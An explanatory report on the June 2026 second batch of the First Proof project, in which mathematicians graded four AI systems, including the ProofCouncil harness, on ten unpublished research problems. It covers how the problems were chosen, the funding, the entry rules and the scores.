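# The second First Proof test of AI on research mathematics, June 2026

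## What First Proof is and what it tested in June 2026

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. In its second batch, in June 2026, four AI systems attempted ten such problems, each from a different field of mathematics, and about 30 anonymous specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The official report, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), counts an answer as passing if it is essentially flawless or needs only minor revisions, and "solved" has that meaning here. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The best system, ProofCouncil, a program from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six, or seven if one disregards a technical failure that left it with no answer to one problem.

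### Who runs it, and why

Four editors run the project: Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin and Lauren Williams of Harvard University. Moskowitz, a Harvard staff writer, reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that Abouzaid and Ward had the idea and then invited the other two. In February 2026 the four editors and seven other mathematicians released a first batch of ten problems with a founding paper, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage at which the whole mass of dough ferments before the baker divides it into loaves. The February round was similarly meant as an informal trial from which a proper benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) could later develop.

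The founders were unhappy with the tests that existed. Most of them used questions from mathematics contests, which the February paper calls "an artificial domain" with little likeness to what researchers do. There were harder tests, but each had some drawback for this purpose. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred expert-level problems, asks for a number or a formula so that a computer can mark the answer, which means that nobody examines the reasoning. OpenAI paid for it and has access to part of the problems and solutions. RealMath takes its questions from papers already online. IMProofBench does ask for proofs, but keeps its problems private, so outsiders cannot inspect them. (Several of the people behind IMProofBench went on to build ProofCouncil.)

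Published problems are also a poor test because the solution may have been in a model's training data, or the model may find it online, perhaps in different notation. Current systems are so good at searching the literature and translating questions from one form into another that, as Abouzaid and colleagues put it in February, it is hard to separate solving from searching. The team therefore used questions that had come up in a mathematician's own work and whose answers had never been made public, whether online, in a talk or elsewhere.

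AI companies also made announcements about their own models. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*, the project grew out of frustration with an industry that claimed proofs without showing how it had got them. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and one of the principal investigators of UCLA's entry in the June test, later explained the problems with this kind of evidence in a lecture summarised in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Outsiders cannot tell how far human experts steered the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

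The organisers deal with most of this by putting a fixed list of unpublished problems to every system themselves and publishing every answer. This only partly deals with the last point, because an unpublished problem can still be close to a published one. For example, Problem 2 of the June batch, by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a theorem he had published in 2025.

The editors tested only publicly available models and turned down offers to test the companies' internal ones, because they wanted to inform mathematicians and the public about tools that anyone could in principle use. This excluded Google's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, *Nature*). The June scores therefore cover only models available to the public on 28 May 2026, and the companies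 may well have had stronger ones. Abouzaid said in *Scientific American*'s *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the organisers also want to be able to tell young people what the field will look like in a few years, which requires knowing what the systems can do.

### Where the money comes from

The February round had no funding. The newsletter Silicon Reckoner, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, welcomed it as a rare chance for the press to cover mathematics and AI without an industry sponsor. By June, the editors had set up the First Proof Foundation, a US non-profit with charitable status, which had accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. Money from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was still pending. Grants also came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the AI for Math Fund, which the trading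 firm XTX Markets supports.

"Unrestricted" means the donor attaches no conditions. The foundation set its own limits on company money, which goes towards creating the problems and assessing the answers, including a modest research grant for each referee. None of it pays the editors or the foundation's directors. The editors asked other foundations to fund tests of the university teams' systems.

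Still, the editors sought these donations from the companies whose systems they were thinking of testing. OpenAI was both a donor and an entrant, and two of the three university systems ran mainly on its model. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* pointed out that Anthropic gave money and entered nothing. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Anna Gilbert, a mathematician who wrote a problem for the project, compares the situation to drug companies sponsoring researchers or even designing the trials, though she adds that the group was working hard to avoid conflicts of interest. The problem authors had to confirm that they would do no paid work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Blind grading is probably the better protection, since a referee who does not know whose answer they are reading can hardly favour a donor. Even with both measures, the project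 will need money for each new batch it plans to run.

### Proofs, lemmas and harnesses

A proof is a chain of reasoning that starts from definitions and established results and shows that a statement holds in every case it covers. Problem 3 of the June batch, by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich, illustrates what this involves. It concerns any number of coins, each of which lands heads with the same probability *p*. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The coins are tossed independently, and the total is the sum of the weights of those that land heads. This total is *p* on average. For which values of *p* is the probability that the total is at least *p* also at least *p*, whatever the weights?

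Two coins of weight 1/2 show that the inequality fails for every *p* strictly between 1/2 and 1. The total can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so it reaches *p* only when both coins land heads, which happens with probability *p*², less than *p*. This is a complete proof of an easy part of the answer. Three coins of weight 1/3 similarly rule out the values strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. At least two heads are now needed, and the probability of that is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is again less than *p* in that range. The hard part is to show that the inequality holds for smaller *p*, for every number of coins and every choice of weights. Testing examples on a computer cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many cases. Milojević and Sudakov proved it for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspect that it may hold up to 1/3.

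Most of the problems are about the size of a lemma, a statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. The editors asked for problems with a human proof of at most eight pages. Six of the ten come from papers still in preparation. Problem 4 was the first of three somewhat novel steps in an unpublished paper by Larry Guth of MIT, who estimated that the work took about two weeks at a third of his working time. "Research-level" in this test means the sort of thing mathematicians have to prove in their ordinary work. Abouzaid and colleagues said that many of the February problems, which had a limit of about five pages, would not merit publication on their own.

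The systems tested all use language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. A model reads and writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, and companies charge by the token. People usually use a model through a chat window, while other programs use an API (application programming interface) to send it text and get its answer back.

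A program that calls a model many times is known as a harness, and the model it calls is its base model. In a simple harness, Castelvecchi explains, one chatbot answers the question and another checks the answer, often over several rounds. Abouzaid told Scientific American that a harness is meant to make the AI "persist", because a model on its own tends to give up on a hard problem or invent a solution. Three of the four entrants were harnesses: ProofCouncil, the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without an added harness, though Scientific American reports that it combines several models behind the scenes.

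The rules required each system to work in one shot, meaning that nobody could step in after it started. The system received the ten problems as files and had to return its answers within 24 hours. Within that time, a harness could call its base model any number of times, and the rules set no limit on tokens. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem and produced about 470,000 tokens over the whole batch, including its intermediate reasoning. The UCLA harness, built on the same model, produced about 20 million.

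### The part of research that the test covers

The organisers say that First Proof tests only one part of mathematical research, which is finding and proving answers to questions that somebody else has stated precisely. It does not test choosing the questions or developing the definitions and theories that make them approachable. Abouzaid and colleagues illustrated the difference in February with the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces. A test like First Proof could have covered at most Grigori Perelman's proof, which came only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change.

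The editors left the rest out because they had no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure it, which does not show that AI systems cannot ask good questions. The evidence available in June was anecdotal. Srivastava told Moskowitz that AI had so far shown aptitude only for solving, but also mentioned a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was "really good". At the workshop where the authors prepared their problems, a junior mathematician gave the models several recent papers from his field and asked for follow-up questions. By Gilbert's account, one of the resulting questions would make a paper if somebody answered it, and he was both excited and demoralised. The founders estimated that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few questions of First Proof's kind in a year, so one good question in a hundred is perhaps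 a reasonable yield, with the main drawback that somebody has to read the other 99.

Problem 7 shows how much this restriction can matter. Its author, Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA, wrote before the test that the new part was the definition of a geometric object, and that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out once one understood the definition. The problem supplied the definition and asked about one property, and all four systems solved it.

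Finding and proving were not fully separate, however. Only four of the ten problems were statements to prove. Four others were yes-or-no questions, so a system had to settle on the right answer before it could prove it, and Momus tried to prove the wrong answer on two of them. The answer to Problem 3 was a range of values. Problem 9 required a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a description of what they count, and the systems had real freedom in what to propose.

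### From March to June 2026

The whole round took 88 days from announcement to results.

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 March | The editors announce the second batch |
| 14 April | Deadline for teams that want to take part |
| April | Authors prepare problems at a meeting of the Simons Institute in Berkeley |
| 23–30 April | Authors try the problems on public models and drop two of them |
| 28 May | The editors settle on four systems; models must be public by this date |
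| 28 May–1 June | First Proof runs the systems |
| 4–5 June | Referees meet at Harvard to grade the answers |
| 8 June | Grading ends |
| 10 June | The editors publish the results and present them in a webinar |

The refereeing took two days, compared with half a year or more for an ordinary mathematical paper, according to Scientific American. There was reason to hurry, because on 20 May, between the preliminary trials and the test, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry. In April, Gilbert had watched public models struggle with one combinatorial step of her problem. After several weeks of such announcements, she expected models to solve that step too, and her problem ended up in a separate set that the editors released to the public after the test.

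## How the ten problems were chosen

Gilbert recalls about 20 candidate questions, including her own. The editors chose ten for the formal test. They were looking for problems that the public models of April 2026 could not solve, which matters when interpreting the scores.

### What the editors asked for

The editors approached mathematicians in a wide range of fields and places, though mostly in the United States for logistical reasons. Eleven of the 17 authors on the final list work there, and Problem 3 is the only one without a US-based author. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the editors wanted problems that take a "nonstandard insight" to solve and whose answers the author could already prove within the eight-page limit.

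Along with the problem, each author submitted a complete proof with accurate references and a pre-registered statement. The statement is a short note for a general audience of mathematicians that explains what is new in the argument, outlines the proof and describes how hard the problem is, for example by how long it took. Authors wrote it before the test, so they could not lower their assessment of the difficulty after an AI had solved their problem.

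Authors also agreed not to discuss their problem with any AI system before the announcement, except in controlled trials that the project arranged. The ban on paid work for AI companies covered both employment and consulting. At the workshop, the authors argued about whether someone should pay them for their problems. Mathematicians normally pose problems for free, but Gilbert points out that the problems are extremely valuable as data.

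### The preliminary AI tests

From 23 to 30 April, the authors tested their own candidate problems on the public models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic. The editors wanted to be confident that a language model could understand each question, that no standard approach would solve it, and that the answer did not follow from a nearby proof in the literature. The authors ran the OpenAI models at "high" and "xhigh" effort, settings that control how long a model reasons before it answers. Each query had a 30-minute limit.

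The authors accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They used only models available with "zero data retention", which means the provider does not keep the text it receives and so cannot later train a model on the problem.

Gilbert describes a less mechanical process than the official account does. Authors checked whether a model could solve the problem or come close, and read its reasoning to see whether it was on the right track or on "a random walk off into intellectual oblivion". They reworded their questions to get the most out of the models. One author found that the models could solve his problem once he phrased it suitably.

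The models had no web search in this setting and invented references, but the participants had the impression that proofs were more likely to be correct without web access. Gilbert compares this to telling students to stay out of the library for a couple of weeks and try the problem themselves. She gives no figures, but a later observation is consistent with this impression. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Balakin, Bóna and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 research-level questions with definite answers, such as a number or a formula. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of them when it could search the web and run code. When it could search but not run code, it used up its token budget on repeated searches and solved only 68.

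The screening models solved none of the ten problems used in the test. Two other candidates were removed at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a result in the literature, and the other's author withdrew it after a search with a language model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. The problem that Gilbert's colleague found solvable may be one of these two. Both answers were nearly in print already, and no model had needed to come up with an original argument.

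The editors did not screen the problems with GPT-5.5 Pro, the model that three of the four entrants would mainly use, because it was not available with zero data retention. Putting secrecy first seems right for a test built on unpublished problems, but leaving the model out had a large effect on the scores.

### Checking the human proofs and making the final choice

One expert, suggested by the author, then checked each human proof for clarity and correctness, and some authors revised their proofs in response. This is a fairly light check, and mistakes in benchmarks are common. Balakin and colleagues mention that Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and removed another 12 after an AI-assisted review, an error rate of 42%. Similar mistakes would probably do less harm in First Proof because its referees read the whole argument.

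The editors chose the final ten to balance field, location, and how difficult and novel the authors thought the problems were. The ten span a wide range of mathematics, although none is labelled as number theory and several involve combinatorics.

| Problem | Field | Authors | The question, roughly | The authors' estimate of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Dariusz Kalociński, Theodore Slaman | Is there an infinite structure in which every symmetry has an effective definition from some finite set of elements, but no single set works for all of them? | Several days, but not weeks |
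| 2 | Discrete geometry | Richard Schwartz | Prove that √3 is the limit on how short a certain kind of Möbius band made of triangles can be, relative to its width | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows Schwartz's earlier proof; possibly years without it |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Aleksa Milojević, Benny Sudakov | For which *p* does the weighted coin total reach *p* with probability at least *p*? | Hard to judge; "a nice note", not a breakthrough |
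| 4 | Metric geometry | Larry Guth | Prove a constraint on the sizes of two four-dimensional boxes when a map wraps one over the other without enlarging any area | About two weeks at a third of his working time |
| 5 | Stochastic partial differential equations | Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly, Lorenzo Zambotti | Does a heat equation with random noise and a concentrated push at zero have at most one statistical equilibrium? | 4–5 weeks, with the right mix of people |
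| 6 | Lattice theory | Joshua Greene, Duncan McCoy | Prove that a lattice built from a certain kind of weighted tree has a vertex that does not split in a particular way | 4–5 months |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Sucharit Sarkar | Is it always possible to shrink a space built from crossing diagrams to a point? | A few hours |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Sam Payne, Jidong Wang | Does an order-reversing symmetry of a matroid (an abstract model of independence) extend to a larger family of geometric objects? | Within reach of an advanced graduate student |
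| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Sylvie Corteel, John Lentfer | What do certain coefficients of an algebraic series count? | No time given; "not too long" once one knows a trick |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli | Prove that algebras combined according to a graph have a property called proper proximality | Two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student |

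The last column is not a reliable way to rank the problems, because some authors reported how long they had taken, while others estimated how long a student would take. The estimates for Problems 1 and 2 also depend almost entirely on what the solver has read. A referee thought that an expert who knew the right recent papers could solve Problem 1 in a few hours.

The 4–5 months for Problem 6 also cover more than the problem itself, because Greene and McCoy spent that time on a conjecture that Walter Neumann and Don Zagier made in 1985. The test problem adds the assumption that only one vertex of the tree has a weight below its number of neighbours. *Tree Lattices and the Neumann-Zagier conjecture* (Greene, Issa and McCoy, 2026), which came out in October, settles the conjecture without that assumption.

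Problem 3 fits the rule about solved problems only loosely, because its authors could only partly answer their own question. Their proof for very small *p* relied on partial progress on the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which says that if *n* numbers sum to at least zero, and *n* is at least 4*k*, then at least $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ of the groups of *k* numbers also sum to at least zero. In their pre-registered statement, Milojević and Sudakov suspected that extending the result to every *p* up to 1/3 might be about as hard as proving the conjecture, which they called "a very hard task" after almost 40 years of attempts. Five months later, *A proof of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture* (Fan and Chen, 2026) proved it. This extends the inequality in Problem 3 to every *p* up to 1/4 and leaves open mainly the range between 1/4 and 1/3.

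The estimates were also not much use for predicting what AI could do. Two systems gave essentially flawless answers to Problem 6, but no system solved Problem 4, which had taken Guth the equivalent of three or four full working days. Payne and Wang were the only authors to put numbers on their expectations. For Problem 8, which no system passed, they gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60–70% chance of finding the right answer and constructing the required map, and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly.

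Lauren Williams told Castelvecchi that it was unclear whether the unsolved problems were harder than the others. She thought they tended to be further from the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas of the proof. Problem 10 does not fit this pattern very well, since its human proof adapts a published argument about groups that Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and a co-author made in 2024, yet no system managed the adaptation.

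### What the screen does to the score

A problem could enter the test only if a human had proved it, at least in part, in a few pages and several good models had then failed to solve it. The first condition favors easier problems and the second favors harder ones, so ProofCouncil's score of six out of ten could be higher or lower than its success rate on typical research lemmas.

The test is easier than research because each problem had to have a human proof. A mathematician trying to prove a possible lemma does not know whether it is true, let alone whether it has an eight-page proof. Many such attempts fail or end in a 40-page proof, and those lemmas could not become First Proof problems.

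The AI screen makes the test harder. Suppose that the screening models can solve a share *s* of typical lemmas, and that a stronger system solves all of these and a share *r* of the rest. Its success rate on typical lemmas is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*,

but a screened test measures only *r*. For ProofCouncil, *r* was 0.6. If *s* is 0.1, which roughly matches two dropped candidates out of 20, the overall rate is 0.64, so the screen hardly matters. If *s* is 0.5, the rate is 0.8. The true *s* is probably well above 0.1, because the editors had asked for problems that need an unusual idea, and the authors presumably left their routine lemmas at home. Nobody knows how many of those there were.

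A problem that the models failed to solve in the screen is also not necessarily far out of their reach. Balakin and colleagues put the Leipzig benchmark's questions to much the same models that spring. After one attempt each by ten models, 41 of the 100 questions remained unsolved. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then tried every question 20 times each, which reduced the number to 16. Three attempts each by GPT-5.5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think left only two. Luck plays a large part in a single attempt: Opus solved 19 questions at least once but no more than three times in 20 tries. The Leipzig questions asked for an answer rather than a proof, so the number of unsolved problems would surely fall more slowly in First Proof. First Proof's problem authors also reworded their questions, which made the April screen more demanding than a single attempt. I would still expect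 repeated attempts to solve more of the problems, and the June results fit that pattern.

In April, one model failed on all ten problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a stronger related model, later solved five of them with one prompt each.

If the editors had been able to screen with GPT-5.5 Pro and had dropped the problems it solved, they would have had to replace about half of the test. The replacements would have been harder for every system built on that model, so the same systems would probably have scored much lower. The choice of screening models also put Momus at a disadvantage. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already failed on every problem in the set, while the other three entrants relied mainly on a model that was not used in the screening. A low score for Momus is therefore weaker evidence against its harness than it looks.

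One way to avoid these difficulties is to draw problems at random, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) does with open conjectures from recent preprints. This gives a success rate for a population that can at least be described. Unlike First Proof's problems, which were known to be solvable, open conjectures have no known proof, so a low score could simply mean that they are false or out of everyone's reach.

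### What "unpublished" does and does not guarantee

Each problem's proof had to be unpublished, but the question could already be public, and so could a proof of something very similar. At least one question was already public, although Castelvecchi wrote in *Nature* that none had appeared in the literature or on the internet. *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean* (Milojević and Sudakov, 2026), the paper behind Problem 3, cites an earlier post on the public forum Math StackExchange that asks the question, and a 2023 article on a variant of it. An older paper had already proved the inequality whenever *p* is 1 divided by a whole number.

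After writing their paper, they also learned that in 2015 the mathematician Csóka had derived related probability inequalities from generalisations of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. Their pre-registered statement had named the connection to this conjecture as the main novelty of their argument, so two specialists had missed published work close to their key idea. ProofCouncil, the only system to pass Problem 3, missed the connection too.

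Problem 2 was the closest to an existing result. Schwartz's *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band*, online since 2023, proves that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. It shows that every such band contains a "T-pattern", two perpendicular straight segments that lie in one plane without crossing, and then derives the bound from that pattern. The human proof for Problem 2 takes the same two steps. Problem 2 uses triangles instead of smooth surfaces, but Schwartz had already worked with bands made of flat triangles in *On The Optimal Paper Moebius Band* (2020). Problem 2 was new in that its maps shorten some edges of each triangle and lengthen others, while those in the 2020 paper preserve all lengths.

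Schwartz was open about having phrased the problem so that an AI could not apply his theorem directly. It would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand the argument and adapt it to a different kind of map. Three systems passed by adapting his argument. This takes skill, and mathematicians do it all the time, but it is a much smaller achievement than solving a problem that had been open for almost 50 years.

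The screen was meant to catch problems whose solutions were close to an existing proof. Problem 2 got through because the April models failed to use the one that existed. They had no web search, so they could draw only on their training and what the author put in the prompt. In the June test, systems could download some papers and had up to 24 hours. An obscure source missing from the screening models' answers could therefore have gone unnoticed in April and still have helped in June.

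Such leaks had happened in the February batch. Scientific American reported that a nearly identical proof for one problem already existed, and that an archived copy of an author's website contained a sketch of the proof for another. The models still failed to fill in the gaps in the sketch.

Secrecy could protect the June problems only until 10 June, when the editors published the human proofs, the AI answers and the referee reports. Systems that attempt the problems after that date can look up the solutions, and newer models may have trained on them.

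## The four AI systems and how they were run

In February, the entrants ran their own systems, and outsiders could not tell how much human help the systems had received. For the June test, the organisers wrote strict entry rules and ran every system themselves.

### Who could enter

Entrants had to use models that were public by 28 May 2026 and solve the problems in one shot within 24 hours. Abouzaid and colleagues set three further conditions:

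- The system logs all the tokens it sends and receives, including the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.
- First Proof may publish all the answers, logs and code on 10 June.
- It performs about as well as the best public models do when they get a single prompt.

A public model given one prompt per problem also met these conditions, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro entered this way. The promise to publish code covers only the harnesses, because the companies that own the underlying models keep them closed.

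In March, the organisers seemed willing to admit internal models that they could run themselves. Abouzaid told Scientific American, "If it is not a public model, then we need to run it." But the final rules excluded all internal models, including Aletheia and the full Claude Mythos. Google's and Anthropic's public models appeared only inside the university teams' harnesses.

Williams told Scientific American that the restriction was justified because the project is a public service. Outsiders also cannot check an internal model's reported score by repeating the test. But the official report says in a footnote that the public models are available to everyone only "given sufficient funding", and two of the harnesses cost thousands of dollars to run.

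Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has run informal benchmarks, would have liked the test to include internal models from the three main labs as well. He told Castelvecchi that this would have shown "where the actual frontier currently is". In February, by Scientific American's count, public models solved three of the ten problems, even with harnesses that outsiders built around them, while Google's and OpenAI's internal systems together solved eight, at least partially. The gap may have come from better models, better harnesses, or help from mathematicians that the companies did not disclose. First Proof could have ruled out human help in June by running an internal system on its own machines, but no internal system took part, so the June test could not explain the gap.

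Williams and Barreto seem to want answers to different questions, and both are worth asking. A separate category for internal models could have addressed both, but the companies would have had to let First Proof publish the logs of an unreleased system, and they might well have refused.

### How First Proof ran the systems

The organisers rented computers from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Each system got a fresh virtual machine with eight virtual processors, 64 GB of memory and no graphics chips. Each machine was about as powerful as a good desktop computer, which was enough because the models ran in the data centres of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Renting the machines cost less than $35 for the whole test.

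A script copied the team's code and a file with the ten problems onto the machine. It then built and started a container, a package that holds a program and the software it needs. The container could call the models and download some material, such as papers, but only the operator could connect to it from outside. Once the program finished or 24 hours had passed, First Proof collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down. According to Moskowitz, even the people running the test knew the systems only as A, B, C and D.

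Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", whereas in February it was "not verified". They do not explain why they wrote "near". One remaining loophole is that the teams wrote the code and the container had internet access, so a dishonest team could in theory have had its program contact a person, though this would have been a foolish risk because the code and logs were going to be public.

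Each answer had to be a separate document of at most 12 pages, compared with eight for the human proofs. It had to be written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting format in mathematics, and compile without changes in Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor. The organisers did try to fix minor formatting errors.

The editors left GPT-5.5 Pro out of the April screen to keep the problems secret, but three of the entrants relied on it. Running them in June therefore meant sending the problems to OpenAI, probably without zero data retention, unless OpenAI had changed its terms by then. This mattered much less than it would have in April, because the editors were about to publish the problems and solutions.

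The four systems differed greatly in how much text they generated:

| System | Models it called | How it worked | Output tokens per problem, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro; also GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | One model writes a proof and another reviews it, over many rounds | 0.14–6.43 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | Many queries to the same model | 0.84–3.29 |
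| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | No others | One prompt per problem | 0.02–0.06 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Many calls, coordinated by a program called an orchestrator | 4.60–15.50 |

The token counts include the models' reasoning and leave out Problem 6 for ProofCouncil, which produced no answer to it.

### How ProofCouncil works

The official report lists this system as "IMProofBench ProofCouncil", and Scientific American calls it IMProofBench, which is the name of the team's earlier benchmark. The benchmark's problems range from hard questions for a graduate oral exam to open research questions, according to *IMProofBench* (2025).

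ProofCouncil is built around two instances of GPT-5.5 Pro, both set to the highest reasoning effort. One is the "author", which writes the proof, and the other is the "critic", which reviews it. As Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues explain in *ProofCouncil* (2026), the harness works as follows:

1. The author model reads the problem and writes three files: the proof, a set of research notes and a bibliography. It can run code and search the web.
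2. The critic, which has the same tools, reviews the files and states whether the proof is complete and correct.
3. The author model receives the review and revises its files. It can also send one question to a "council" of three models and one task to a "compute worker", and it gets their replies at the start of the next round. It states whether it considers the answer ready.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. The critic remembers its earlier reviews, but every three rounds the harness replaces it with a fresh critic that has no memory of them.
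5. If a critic that remembers earlier rounds accepts the proof, a fresh critic checks it again. The harness stops once a fresh critic has accepted the proof and the author model has marked it as ready.
6. If this never happens, the harness stops when it reaches its maximum number of rounds, its budget or its time limit, and submits what it has.

The research notes record definitions, partial results, calculations and failed approaches, so that the author model can continue from one round to the next without starting again. Under its instructions, the author model must not leave a gap open while it has a plausible way to close it. If gaps remain, the proof must end with a list of them, explaining what the model tried and what it would take to close each one.

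The critic is instructed to act as a strict referee. It goes through the proof paragraph by paragraph, looks up the cited results on the web and checks calculations by running code. It should accept only a complete solution of the stated problem that follows First Proof's formatting rules. The team regularly replaces the critic because the earlier conversation can affect its judgement. For instance, a critic may be too easily satisfied by an attempt to fix an objection it raised. In the final check, the fresh critic does not even see the author model's summary of its thinking.

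The council consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another instance of GPT-5.5 Pro. Each receives the current files and the question, and answers in up to about 600 words without seeing the others' answers. The models are instructed to act like research collaborators and suggest other approaches or related literature, even when the question is whether something is correct. Vetting was mostly the critic's job, although Castelvecchi wrote that the council vetted or improved ChatGPT's answers.

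The compute worker handles longer tasks and has about an hour for each. It is based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and runs on GPT-5.5 with software for algebra and number theory. It keeps its files between rounds and can download whole papers. The author model can search the web but cannot download files, and its own code runs without internet access.

The team used AI coding tools, under human direction, to write most of the harness. It published the code along with a library for building similar systems. With the library, a person can also take the place of a model, for example to review a draft halfway through a run. The team added this option after the June test, whose rules would have forbidden it.

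### What each part of ProofCouncil contributed

Schmitt and colleagues report that the critic kept ProofCouncil from accepting wrong proofs on almost all the problems. The fresh critics mattered most on Problem 10, where the critic with memory accepted seven versions of the proof and a fresh critic rejected each one. Without this extra check, ProofCouncil would have declared the problem solved at the first of those versions. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete and asked for major revisions, so the answer still did not pass.

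On Problem 8, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof relied on a technical claim that it did not prove and its cited papers did not support. The team then asked GPT-5.5 Pro to reassess the answer in stages. Given only the answer, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions, which would have been a passing grade. It changed this to major revisions after seeing the human proof, and after reading the referee reports it agreed that the central claim was unproven. The model underestimated how serious the gap was until it had a correct proof to compare, so more rounds with the same critic would probably not have fixed it.

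The team also counts Problem 3 as a failure of the critic, because it rejected every version of an answer that the referees passed. I think the rejections were defensible, because the critic was instructed to accept only an answer that "fully solves the stated problem", and ProofCouncil settled the weighted-coin inequality only for *p* above 1/3 and for certain fractions below it. However, the human authors had only a partial answer themselves, and the referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and novel. ProofCouncil still got credit because the harness keeps working after a rejection and submits its latest version when it runs out of rounds, money or time.

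According to the token logs that Abouzaid and colleagues published, ProofCouncil wrote at most 400,000 tokens on each of Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, which suggests that it finished them after a few rounds. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the same four with a single prompt. ProofCouncil wrote at least 1.6 million tokens on each of the other five problems it answered. It passed two of these, Problems 3 and 5, which are the only ones that it solved and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not. The extra rounds therefore seem to have helped on two of the five problems.

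The council also contributed to both. Schmitt and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 Pro was its strongest and most expensive member and had useful ideas on Problems 3, 5 and 10. Claude Opus 4.7 suggested a correct direction on Problem 3 and made useful comments on Problem 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much cheaper and less decisive, though it helped confirm the approach to Problem 5 and pointed to relevant analogies on Problem 3. GPT-5.5 Pro was also the model writing the proof, so the benefit may come more from putting a specific question to a model that starts afresh than from combining models from different companies.

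The compute worker was most active on the five problems that took ProofCouncil longest. It searched the literature and tested claims from the drafts, and in several cases it found a counterexample or showed that an intermediate claim failed. It was more useful for checking specific claims than for finding a new strategy.

All these findings come from a single run on nine problems. The team reports no runs with one of the parts removed, so it is hard to say, for example, how many problems ProofCouncil would have solved without the council.

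### The trial on researchers' open problems

Before the June test, the team tried ProofCouncil on open problems from working mathematicians. It asked everyone in ETH Zurich's mathematics department for problems and also received some from other institutions. Schmitt told Castelvecchi that 30 problems arrived within days. GPT-5.5 Pro checked whether each problem was clearly stated, and when necessary the team corrected the wording with the person who had sent it. The team also added three public problems posed by Paul Erdős, for a total of 33.

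Of the 30 researchers' problems, three ended in technical errors without any answer. The team sent the other answers to the people who had posed the problems, and 21 of them replied:

| Researcher's assessment | Answers |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not fully verified | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No apparent errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier problem than the one intended | 2 |

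Five complete solutions out of 30 is a much lower rate than ProofCouncil's six out of ten in the June test. The lower rate is expected, since nobody knew whether these problems had a short proof. As Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge, the rate is also a poor measure of the finished system, because they kept adjusting the instructions and fixing bugs between runs. For most of the trial, ProofCouncil could work for only ten rounds. The team raised this to 200 for the last set of ten problems, so in practice only the 24-hour limit constrained it.

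None of the 21 researchers reported a false proof among the answers that claimed to solve the stated problem. One of the 30 problems came from a member of the team, who gave the answer to three outside experts. They judged the results new and the argument probably correct. In June, however, ProofCouncil's critic accepted the faulty proof for Problem 8.

The two misread problems point to a weakness that this kind of harness cannot easily fix. If the author model misreads a question in a way that makes it easier, the critic usually misreads it the same way and finds nothing wrong. Someone who knows the question's intended meaning has to catch the mistake.

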